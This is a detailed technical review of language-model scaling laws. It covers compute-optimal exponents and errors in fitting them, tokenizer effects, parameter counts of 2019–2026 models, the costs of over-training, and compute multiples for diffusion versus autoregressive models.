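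Pearce and Song call counting the primary cause of the disagreement, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments it accounts for only 38 per cent of the change in the exponent on RefinedWeb and 48 per cent on OpenWebText2. The findings differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain an exponent of 0.73, not 0.88. Their test models were also so small that the vocabulary matrices held most of the parameters. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the old counting and warm-up, they got an exponent of 0.717, close to the adjusted figure of 0.73.

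Tuning also changes the slope of the loss curve. In these experiments, shortening the warm-up and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest. Suppose a well-tuned family of models reaches 3.6 nats at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 2.9 at 10²⁰, which gives an exponent of 0.047. If poor settings add 0.2 nats at the smaller budget only, the exponent rises to 0.059. The family seems to improve faster with scale, but only because its small models are worse. A diffusion model with settings suited only to large runs could appear to catch up with autoregressive models for the same reason.

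In the 2020 setup, the extra loss of the small models happened to roughly offset the compute that the team had left out. The original and fully corrected curves of loss against compute therefore nearly coincide, even though the original advice on model size was wrong.

### Errors in curve fitting

Researchers who count and train correctly can still make mistakes when they fit a curve to the results. To check Chinchilla's loss formula, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data from a figure in the original paper that showed each run as a dot. The dot's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. They fitted the formula to 240 runs, excluding five with unusually high losses and very little data for their model size.

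The published constants have two faults. The original fitting procedure averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the objective so small that the optimiser's stopping rule took effect before the constants reached their best values. The original team later confirmed this. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data penalty by 13 per cent, or 0.04 nats, for a run on 100 billion tokens.

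| Constant | Original, before rounding | Refitted | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Size exponent | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. Besiroglu's refit gives an 80 per cent interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.54, which includes 0.5, the value at which parameters and data grow equally.

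Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) deliberately varied the fitting choices in *(Mis)Fitting*. When they started the optimiser from the published Chinchilla constants, it settled almost exactly there, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. The choice of runs also affected the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter led to a recommendation of fewer than 18 at large budgets, and using only runs with at least 22 led to a recommendation of more than 22. Readers often can't check for such problems. Of the 51 scaling papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 23 don't describe how they optimised the fit, and 15 don't explain how they counted parameters or FLOPs.

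The number of compute budgets used in a fit can affect the estimated size exponent more than random variation between runs. Saunders and colleagues got an exponent of 0.454 from two budgets, 0.537 from three and 0.556 from all four. Repeating some of the runs with different random seeds would have changed the exponent by less than 0.01.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Studies also differ in how much text a token holds. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, therefore measured loss in bits per byte:

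bits per byte = nats per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

The factor 0.693 is ln 2, which converts nats to bits. In English text, a letter or a space usually takes one byte, so "The cat sat down" takes 16 bytes. The earlier losses for this sentence, 1.73 nats per token with four tokens and 1.38 with five, both come to 0.62 bits per byte.

With real models, nats per token can reverse the ranking. These are the best results that Limisiewicz and colleagues obtained with 10²⁰ FLOPs, with an approximate conversion in the last column:

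| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Bits per byte | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 1.052 | 0.74 |
| BPE with 90% of its vocabulary disabled | 3.71 | 0.955 | 2.46 |
| BPE | 4.57 | 0.946 | 3.00 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 0.953 | 4.07 |

Byte pair encoding (BPE), the usual method, builds tokens by merging pairs of symbols that often occur together. SuperBPE also allows tokens that span several words. The character model has by far the lowest loss per token, because a single character is easy to guess, but it is the worst at predicting the text as a whole.

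Bits per byte works only for comparisons on the same text. When Limisiewicz and colleagues doubled the length of English text with dummy bytes, bits per byte fell from 0.960 to 0.492, though the text contained just as much information.

The tokenizer also changes the best number of tokens per parameter. The team trained 988 models with an adjustable token length and another 320 with ordinary tokenizers. For English, the best ratio was close to 60 bytes per parameter, whatever the length of the tokens. That is about 13 tokens per parameter with BPE and nearly 60 with single characters, so the usual rule of 20 can't carry over unchanged from one tokenizer to another. (These ratios leave embeddings out of N.)

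For ordinary tokenizers, N and D both grew roughly as C^0.50, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.47 to 0.53 for the data exponent. The team got this result even though it left out embeddings and used one learning rate for every model size, two choices that had distorted the 2020 result. Both distortions shrink with scale, and the team's budgets reached 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 80 times the largest in Porian and colleagues' main sweeps.

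The ranking of tokenizers depends on compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, full BPE was 0.018 bits per byte better than BPE with 90 per cent of its vocabulary disabled, but at 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs it was 0.001 worse. The second difference is tiny, but a fit across all the runs also indicated that shorter tokens become preferable as compute grows. A tokenizer can therefore slightly change the slope of a scaling line as well as its height.

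### Text, context length and architecture

DeepSeek found a size exponent close to Hoffmann and colleagues' on its main dataset but 0.578 on OpenWebText2. It attributed the difference to OpenWebText2's higher quality and concluded that better text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens. Text quality may still affect the exponent, but these results don't establish that it does.

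In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared transformers with xLSTMs, modern descendants of the LSTM, under one protocol. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs on the same text with the same tokenizer. An xLSTM's computation grows in proportion to the length of the context, while a transformer's attention computation grows with the square of the length because attention relates every token to every earlier one. The team counted operations in detail because 6ND ignores the part of the computation that differs between the two designs.

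The xLSTM had a lower loss at every level of compute they tested. The size exponents were 0.575 for the transformer and 0.547 for the xLSTM, but separate fits at three context lengths, using fewer budgets, show how little that difference means:

| Context length in tokens | Transformer | xLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.553 | 0.555 |
| 8,192 | 0.577 | 0.541 |
| 16,384 | 0.569 | 0.566 |

The two architectures differ noticeably only at a context length of 8,192 tokens. Changing the context length moves either exponent about as much as changing the architecture does. The transformer's exponent of 0.575 is close to the 0.571 that Porian and colleagues found before their last correction, which was to tune each model size separately. Beck and colleagues left out that correction because it would have taken too much compute.

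They also measured how fast loss falls with compute when the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. The exponents were 0.047 to 0.050 for transformers and 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTMs. The transformer's exponent was higher at all five ratios, but only by 0.001 to 0.003. The xLSTM's advantage is therefore a lower loss at the same compute rather than a faster decline as compute grows.

Estimates of the irreducible loss were less stable. The xLSTM's ranged from about 1.07 to 1.20 nats, depending on how much weight the fit gave to large errors.

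### How far the exponents spread

These are the main published exponents for autoregressive transformers. Where a study gives only one, the other follows from C = 6ND.

| Study | N grows as C to the power | D grows as C to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, before adjustment | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, adjusted | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek, OpenWebText2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Beck and colleagues | 0.55–0.58 | 0.42–0.43 |
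| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Porian and colleagues, fully corrected | 0.50–0.52 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues, ordinary tokenizers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pearce and Song, all parameters | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.46–0.50 | 0.50–0.54 |

Without the 2020 figures and the faulty 0.46, the exponents range from 0.49 to 0.58 for N and from 0.42 to 0.51 for D. If a diffusion study reports a size exponent of 0.55 and a separate autoregressive study reports 0.50, the difference may have nothing to do with diffusion. Even within one study, a difference of 0.03 could be due to context length.

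This uncertainty about the exponent does limited harm to the yardstick. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.58 gives a model 1.9 times as large as an exponent of 0.49 does. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, training a model that is too large by that factor wastes only about 13 per cent of the compute.

Errors in the loss exponent matter far more. Suppose two scaling curves start at the same loss, one with an exponent of 0.050 and the other with 0.047. After compute has grown 10,000-fold, their losses differ by 2.8 per cent, and the model with the smaller exponent needs about 1.8 times as much compute to match the other. Yet the exponents in Beck and colleagues' own transformer fits vary by at least 0.003.

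Comparing models by their gap in loss at each budget, under a shared protocol, is more dependable. Saunders and colleagues did this with a transformer, the recurrent network RWKV and a spiking version of RWKV. Between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the gap between the transformer and ordinary RWKV stayed between 0.15 and 0.17 nats, while the extra loss from spiking fell steadily from 0.34 to 0.23. That fall is probably real because it is several times larger than the fluctuation in the other gap, but the baselines had only one run per configuration and the budgets covered a 33-fold range.

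## Parameters and training tokens of the models actually built

Few recent language models follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers now use hundreds or thousands, mainly because a smaller model costs less to run. Developers of diffusion models do the same, but with less compute. The largest training run of a diffusion model from scratch used about an eighteenth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model of 2026 (anyone can download its parameters).

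### Autoregressive models from 2019 to 2026

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their developers report both total and active parameter counts. Compute in this table is 6 × active parameters × tokens, which leaves out attention and any later fine-tuning.

| Year | Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOPs) |
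|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | unpublished | unknown | unknown |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 70 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 2024 | Llama 3 405B | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | Qwen3 235B | 235 | 22 | 36 | 1,640 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 480 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
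| 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 710 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | K2-Horizon 375B | 379 | 24 | 15.1 | 640 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The last four rows use figures from *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5 Scales Up*, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

Training compute grew 120-fold in the four years between GPT-3 and Llama 3 405B, or by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Tokens grew 52-fold and parameters only 2.3-fold, so most of the increase went into data, the reverse of the 2020 advice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, and the datasets of language models by a little under four. The supply of human text is finite, and some developers now supplement it with synthetic text, which makes up about 10 trillion tokens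 of K2-Horizon's pre-training data.

Most of the parameters that open-weight developers have added since 2024 are inactive for any given token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3 405B but activates an eighth as many per token, and it took about a quarter of the compute to train. Some models are even larger. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

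The leading closed laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not publish parameter counts, token counts or training compute for their strongest models. Some open-weight models also lack a published token count. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open-weight models, marks the token count for xAI's Grok-1 as undisclosed. The table therefore covers only the frontier autoregressive models whose figures are public.

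### Total and active parameters

In a dense transformer, every token passes through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in most layers with many smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Many designs also have a shared expert that processes every token.

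*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a full count for one such model. Each of its 23 expert layers has 128 experts of 9.98 million parameters and a shared expert of 19.96 million. The router picks six experts per token, which gives

stored in experts: 23 × (128 × 9.98 + 19.96) million = 29.8 billion

used for each token: 23 × (6 × 9.98 + 19.96) million = 1.8 billion

The rest of the network adds 1.9 billion to both figures, bringing the total to 31.7 billion parameters and the active count to 3.75 billion. Leaving out the input embedding, as NVIDIA does, lowers the active count to 3.31 billion. The choice of what to count, which distorted the early scaling laws, also changes the reported sizes of these models.

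Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, so N in 6ND should be that count. The memory needed to store the model depends on the total. Quality appears to depend on both. *K2-Horizon* trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 36 billion, 4.7 billion of them active, on the same 22 trillion tokens. The mixture of experts matched the dense model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, with about a seventh of the active parameters. It also had a new attention design, so the feed-forward experts may not explain the whole result. Still, a dense diffusion model compared with a sparse autoregressive one could look several times less efficient for reasons unrelated to diffusion.

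"Tokens per parameter" is ambiguous for these models because it can refer to total or active parameters. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* divides by the total, which gives 91 for DBRX, a 2024 model from Databricks, while dividing by the active count gives 333. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a study of repeated training data, uses the active count and keeps the ratio at about 20 while total size ranges from 82 million to 765 million parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 670 tokens per active parameter and 21 per total parameter. The second figure is close to Chinchilla's ratio by coincidence. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their advice from dense models, so it doesn't settle which count to use.

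### The lifetime cost of a model

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of using a model to the cost of training it. Processing a token takes about 2N FLOPs once training is over, so a model that processes T tokens over its lifetime costs

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

A developer who wants a particular loss can reach it with a large model and little data or a small model and a lot of data. Minimising lifetime compute at a fixed loss, using the Chinchilla formula, gives

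α × A/N^α = (1 + T/(3D)) × β × B/D^β

With T = 0, this is the earlier condition for compute-optimal training. As T grows, the bracket grows, so the best model is smaller and trains on more tokens, which gives it a larger size penalty and a smaller data penalty.

Suppose that a developer wants the loss of a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, which is 2.03 nats under the refitted formula. These four models all reach it (compute is in units of 10²³ FLOPs):

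| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Lifetime compute, T = 2 trillion | Lifetime compute, T = 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 0.60 trillion | 20 | 1.08 | 2.28 | 7.08 |
| 20 billion | 0.97 trillion | 49 | 1.17 | 1.97 | 5.17 |
| 12 billion | 2.43 trillion | 203 | 1.75 | 2.23 | 4.15 |
| 8 billion | 8.64 trillion | 1,080 | 4.15 | 4.47 | 5.75 |

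The 30-billion-parameter model takes the least compute to train. But if the model will process 10 trillion tokens in use, the 12-billion-parameter model needs 41 per cent less compute over its lifetime, despite needing 62 per cent more for training. Shrinking the model further eventually stops saving compute, because the amount of training data required rises steeply. A model with fewer than about 4.5 billion parameters cannot reach this loss with any amount of data.

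Ten trillion tokens is not much for a popular model to process. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026 on OpenRouter alone, a platform that gives access to many models.

FLOPs also understate the hardware time needed to serve a few users at a time. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that the hardware spends far more time in this case moving parameters from memory than calculating with them. This and the limited memory of phones and personal computers are further reasons to prefer a small model. K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model, designed for consumer hardware, was trained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 5,800 per parameter outside the vocabulary matrices. Training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, 85 per cent of the amount used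 to train Chinchilla, which is nearly 20 times the size.

### Scaling laws for over-trained models

The performance of such models would be hard to predict if scaling laws held only near the compute-optimal ratio. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that quality was still improving at that ratio. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether the improvement was also predictable.

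They wrote M for the number of tokens per parameter, D/N. Since C = 6ND, it follows that N = √(C/(6M)) and D = √(CM/6). Putting these into the Chinchilla formula, with α and β assumed equal, gives

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η), where η = α/2

M appears only inside the bracket, so over-training should raise the line that plots loss above the floor without changing its slope. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. The lines for different ratios were nearly parallel, as expected.

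They then fitted the formula to five small runs, four at a ratio of 20 and one at 320, which together took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The formula accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that needed 300 times as much compute. A second formula, which converts loss into the average error on 17 tasks, predicted the error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point.

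The team tuned training settings only at 20 tokens per parameter, so better settings for the over-trained models might have shifted their lines. Current models also go well beyond the tested range, with the small K2-Horizon model at about nine times the highest ratio in the study.

Because the lines are parallel, over-training by a given ratio multiplies the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter and η is about 0.18, as in the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 640 tokens per parameter needs about 2.7 times the compute of a balanced model to reach the same loss. Published models are therefore poor substitutes for the compute-optimal autoregressive line.

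### Diffusion models

The first large diffusion language models had about a billion parameters, and their developers trained them from scratch. Plaid 1B, from 2023, was the continuous model behind Gulrajani and Hashimoto's 64-fold estimate. SMDM, from 2024, was a masked model with 1.1 billion parameters. Later models are larger, and some developers save compute by starting from a finished autoregressive model and teaching it to do diffusion:

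| Year | Model | Start | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | LLaDA | from scratch | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 290 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 2025 | Dream 7B | converted from Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 7 | 18 + 0.6 | 2,700 | 7.8 × 10²³ |
| 2025 | Uniform diffusion model | from scratch | 10 | 10 | 0.17 | 17 | 1.0 × 10²² |
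| 2026 | iLLaDA | from scratch | 7.6 | 7.6 | 12 | 1,600 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| 2026 | LLaDA MoE v2 | from scratch | 30 | 3 | 23.5 | 7,800 | 4.2 × 10²³ |

Von Rütte and colleagues trained the uniform diffusion model as an experiment to test their scaling law, not as a product. Its token count here is calculated from its size and compute using 6ND. It is the only model in the table with a ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

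LLaDA2.0, another converted model, reached 100 billion parameters in 2025. DiffusionGemma, also a converted model, was released by Google DeepMind in 2026 and has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. Its developers converted it from the finished Gemma 4 model, using less than 10 per cent of that model's training tokens. Dream's diffusion stage used only 3 per cent of its total tokens. Nearly all the compute behind converted models therefore went into autoregressive training, and there is more than one way to decide how much of it to count towards diffusion. Runs from scratch give better evidence of how diffusion itself scales.

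In *LLaDA MoE v2*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an IsoFLOP sweep on small mixture-of-experts diffusion models before training their large one. The optimal number of training tokens grew with the compute budget C as C^0.525, and the optimal compute per token grew as C^0.475. At the large model's budget of about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, these laws give an optimum of about 14 billion active parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The team instead trained a model with 3 billion active parameters on 23.5 trillion tokens, so it is heavily over-trained by its own scaling law. The predicted optimum is only a rough guide, because the sweep stopped at 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 4,000 times below the large model's budget.

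### iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 7B

iLLaDA is the largest diffusion run from scratch by compute in the table. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, kept LLaDA's training objective and its 6.98 billion parameters outside the vocabulary matrices, but trained on five times as many tokens. The total is smaller than LLaDA's because iLLaDA uses one matrix for both the input embedding and the output layer. The team kept the learning rate constant until the loss stopped falling, then gradually lowered it, after which the loss began to fall again.

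They compared the result with LLaDA and with Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model trained on 18 trillion tokens. These are the scores before instruction tuning, in per cent:

| Test | Subject | LLaDA | iLLaDA | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 65.9 | 74.8 | 71.9 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 49.7 | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 45.9 | 60.8 | 51.5 |
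| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 70.5 | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 70.3 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 31.4 | 38.4 | 41.1 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 35.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| MBPP | Programming | 40.0 | 57.8 | 63.6 |
| Average | | 51.1 | 63.9 | 63.3 |

The two models trained on different text, and the quality of that text could easily matter more than its quantity, so comparing them doesn't show that diffusion can match autoregression with a third less data. Both models are also so over-trained that the difference in quantity has little effect. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, training an autoregressive model of this size on 12 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion would raise its loss by less than 0.005 nats.

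The comparison also lacks a control, such as an autoregressive model of the same size trained on iLLaDA's text. That model might have scored well above Qwen2.5, or below it. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the compute for a fully matched comparison.

iLLaDA's narrow lead on average is partly due to its scoring method. On multiple-choice tests, the method reveals the words of each candidate answer one at a time, starting with the word the model is most confident about, and adds up their log-probabilities. Compared with the usual likelihood bound, this raised iLLaDA's score by 0.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 2.3 on HellaSwag. Those two gains account for more than half of the 0.6-point lead in the average.

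After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 scored 77.1 and iLLaDA 67.1 on a slightly different set of tests. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not, but they haven't yet tested that explanation.

Zhu and colleagues compared LLaDA MoE v2 with a version of Qwen3 that is a closer match in design, as both have 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. LLaDA MoE v2 approached Qwen3 on several benchmarks with about 65 per cent of the training tokens. The training text again differed, so this result doesn't provide a compute multiple either. Both diffusion models show that diffusion training from scratch remains workable on more than 10 trillion tokens.

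### The gap in scale

iLLaDA's training compute was slightly below Chinchilla's, four years earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 18 times as much, and Llama 3 405B about 70 times. The difference is mainly in model size. LLaDA MoE v2 trained on 71 per cent as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 16 times the active parameters and 53 times the total.

The controlled experiments are much further from the frontier in compute. The 10-billion-parameter uniform diffusion model used about 1/1,000 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute, and the largest runs by Wang and colleagues, at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, used about 1/30,000.

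## How much more compute diffusion needs for the same loss

In every study that has trained both kinds of model side by side, diffusion language models needed many times the compute of autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, put the factor at 64 for continuous diffusion. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, put it at 16 for masked diffusion, which became the most quoted figure. In 2026 Sahoo and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement, and the first two extended it to other kinds of diffusion:

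| Study | Kind of diffusion | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Hashimoto | Continuous (Plaid) | 64 |
| Nie and colleagues | Masked | 16 |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Masked | 16 |
| | Masked, lower-variance training loss | 14 |
| | Uniform (Duo) | 23 |
| | Hybrid (Eso-LM) | 32 |
| Yang and colleagues | Masked, lower-variance training loss | 14 |
| | Uniform (Duo) | 22 |
| | Continuous (RePlaid) | 20 |
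| | Continuous (RePlaid), no self-conditioning | 27 |
| Wang and colleagues | Masked, lower-variance training loss | 17.8 |

All these figures come from comparing an exact autoregressive loss with a likelihood bound for diffusion. Wang and colleagues lowered their figure from 17.8 to 12.8 by scoring the same models with an exact likelihood, and to as little as 3.0 by also changing the model's design.

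### From a gap in loss to a ratio of compute

The compute multiple compares two budgets at one loss. Let C_D(L) be the smallest budget with which a family of diffusion models reaches loss L, and C_A(L) the smallest budget with which autoregressive models reach it. Then

compute multiple at loss L = C_D(L) / C_A(L)

Each family uses its own best model size, so a study runs an IsoFLOP sweep for both and fits a power law L = a × C^(−α) to the lowest losses. Solving for C gives the budget that a family needs for any loss:

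C = (a/L)^(1/α)

The fits in Wang and colleagues show how this works. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, they give

autoregressive: L = 40.95 × (10²⁰)^(−0.0618) = 2.378 nats

masked diffusion: L = 57.87 × (10²⁰)^(−0.0659) = 2.783 nats

(The second line is the fit for exact likelihoods.) The masked model's loss is 17 per cent higher. The autoregressive line passes through 2.783 nats at a much smaller budget:

C_A = (40.95/2.783)^(1/0.0618) ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

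Dividing 10²⁰ by this gives a multiple of about 12.7. A shortcut skips the intermediate budget:

compute multiple = (2.783/2.378)^(1/0.0618) ≈ 1.17^16.2 ≈ 12.7

The published figure is 12.8 because Wang and colleagues used the masked models' measured loss at this budget instead of the loss on the fitted line.

The power of 16.2 magnifies errors as well as gaps. If one of the losses is wrong by 1 per cent, or less than 0.03 nats, the multiple shifts by about 17 per cent, so 12.7 becomes 10.8 or 14.9. The same formula run backwards shows how close together the headline figures are in terms of loss:

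| Compute multiple | Diffusion loss above autoregressive loss, at equal compute |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% |
| 14 | 18% |
| 16 | 19% |
| 23 | 21% |
| 32 | 24% |
| 64 | 29% |

Reducing the requirement from 16 to 14 times the compute corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 per cent in loss, and reducing it from 23 to 22 times corresponds to about 0.3 per cent. These percentages use Wang and colleagues' autoregressive exponent, so they are only approximate for the other studies.

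The gap between the two fitted lines is meaningful only within the range of the data. The constants 40.95 and 57.87 differ by 41 per cent, but they are the losses the lines give at a budget of a single FLOP, almost 19 orders of magnitude below the smallest real run.

### Continuous diffusion in 2023

Gulrajani and Hashimoto built Plaid, a continuous diffusion model whose embeddings have only 16 numbers each. They ran IsoFLOP sweeps for Plaid and for autoregressive models on budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, not counting the embeddings and the output layer. They trained both kinds of model on 256-token sequences of English web pages from OpenWebText2. The two scaling lines had almost exactly the same slope, so at every budget Plaid needed 64 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss.

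The factor depends heavily on Plaid's design. In a separate test at 1.12 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the two researchers removed one component at a time and measured the likelihood bound on held-out text:

| Version of Plaid | Bound, nats per token |
|---|---|
| Full method | 3.89 |
| Without self-conditioning | 3.98 |
| Full method, half the compute | 4.01 |
| Without a learned noise schedule | 4.17 |
| Without learned embeddings | 4.54 |

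Self-conditioning means the network makes a first guess at the clean text and receives that guess as an extra input. Leaving it out raised the loss nearly as much as halving the compute, and fixing the embeddings or the noise schedule in advance raised it more. Without these components, a continuous model would have needed well over 64 times the compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Gulrajani and Hashimoto described their work as a first attempt at efficient training and expected further engineering to reduce that factor.

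The largest Plaid model, Plaid 1B, has 1.3 billion parameters and took 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train. But on six standard text datasets, it had a higher loss than the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, though a lower one than the 124-million-parameter version.

### The factor of 16 for masked diffusion

Nie and colleagues made the two kinds of network almost identical, with the same depth, width, optimiser settings and tokenizer. The masked model had one extra vocabulary entry, for the mask symbol, and its attention ran in both directions instead of only backwards. Both kinds trained on SlimPajama, which has 627 billion tokens, enough that no run had to repeat any text. Each sequence had 2,048 tokens, and the compute budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, counted as 6ND.

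Estimates of the masked models' bound from a few random maskings are noisy, and an error of 1 per cent in the loss can move the compute multiple from 16 to nearly 19. Using 128 maskings removed many of the outliers from the IsoFLOP curves.

The loss of both kinds of model fell at about the same rate as compute increased, but masked diffusion needed around 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Nie and colleagues pointed out that this was much better than the 64 times Gulrajani and Hashimoto had found for continuous diffusion. But Nie and colleagues used sequences eight times as long, a largest compute budget ten times as high, different text and a different tokenizer. It is therefore impossible to tell from the two figures how much of the difference was due to the kind of diffusion.

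### Four kinds of diffusion under one protocol

Sahoo and colleagues used the same text, tokenizer, sequence length and range of compute budgets as Nie and colleagues, but also tested two other kinds of diffusion. They replaced the network with a diffusion transformer, a design from image generation, and counted FLOPs with a software tool instead of the 6ND rule. Masked diffusion again needed about 16 times the compute, so the original result doesn't depend on one team's network or code.

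They then changed the training loss. The standard loss for masked diffusion divides by the masking rate t, so each masked token counts more when fewer tokens are masked. In a text of 2,048 tokens with t = 0.01, about 20 tokens are masked and each counts 100 times. With t = 0.5, about 1,024 are masked and each counts twice. The total weight is similar in both cases, but in the first it comes from so few predictions that the updates to the network become erratic. The lower-variance loss drops the division by t, so every masked token counts once.

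A model trained this way no longer directly minimises the likelihood bound. When Sahoo and colleagues scored it with that bound, it needed about 14 times the compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Masked diffusion had needed about 16 times, so the saving is about 12 per cent. The paper's introduction misleadingly describes the result as "within about 12% of AR", which would mean a multiple of about 1.12.

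The gain seems to vary in size. Yang and colleagues compare small masked models trained with and without the change. With the change, perplexity fell from 31.8 to 30.8 (0.032 nats) on One Billion Words, but only from 23.2 to 23.1 (0.004 nats) after a long run on OpenWebText. The step from 16 to 14 corresponds to roughly 0.02 nats.

Duo, the uniform diffusion model that Sahoo and colleagues tested, needed about 23 times the compute of autoregression to reach the same loss, and Eso-LM needed about 32 times. Eso-LM can generate part of a text by diffusion and the rest from left to right, but the team trained and tested it in its pure diffusion mode, so the figure of 32 is for diffusion alone. It is higher than Duo's because Eso-LM restricts attention. The model shuffles the tokens, puts the visible ones first and lets each token attend only to those before it in the shuffled order. This lets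 it reuse earlier computation during generation, which ordinary masked diffusion can't do, but leaves it less context for each prediction.

Part of the gap between the compute multiples of 14 for masked diffusion and 23 for uniform diffusion may come from their different likelihood bounds, since nobody knows how far each bound lies above the true loss.

Yang and colleagues added continuous diffusion to the comparison. Their model, RePlaid, keeps Plaid's method but uses the same network as the masked and uniform models. They first repeated the earlier measurements and found compute multiples of 14 for masked diffusion and 22 for Duo. The agreement with the earlier results is reassuring, especially since the two papers report different peak learning rates (4 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴).

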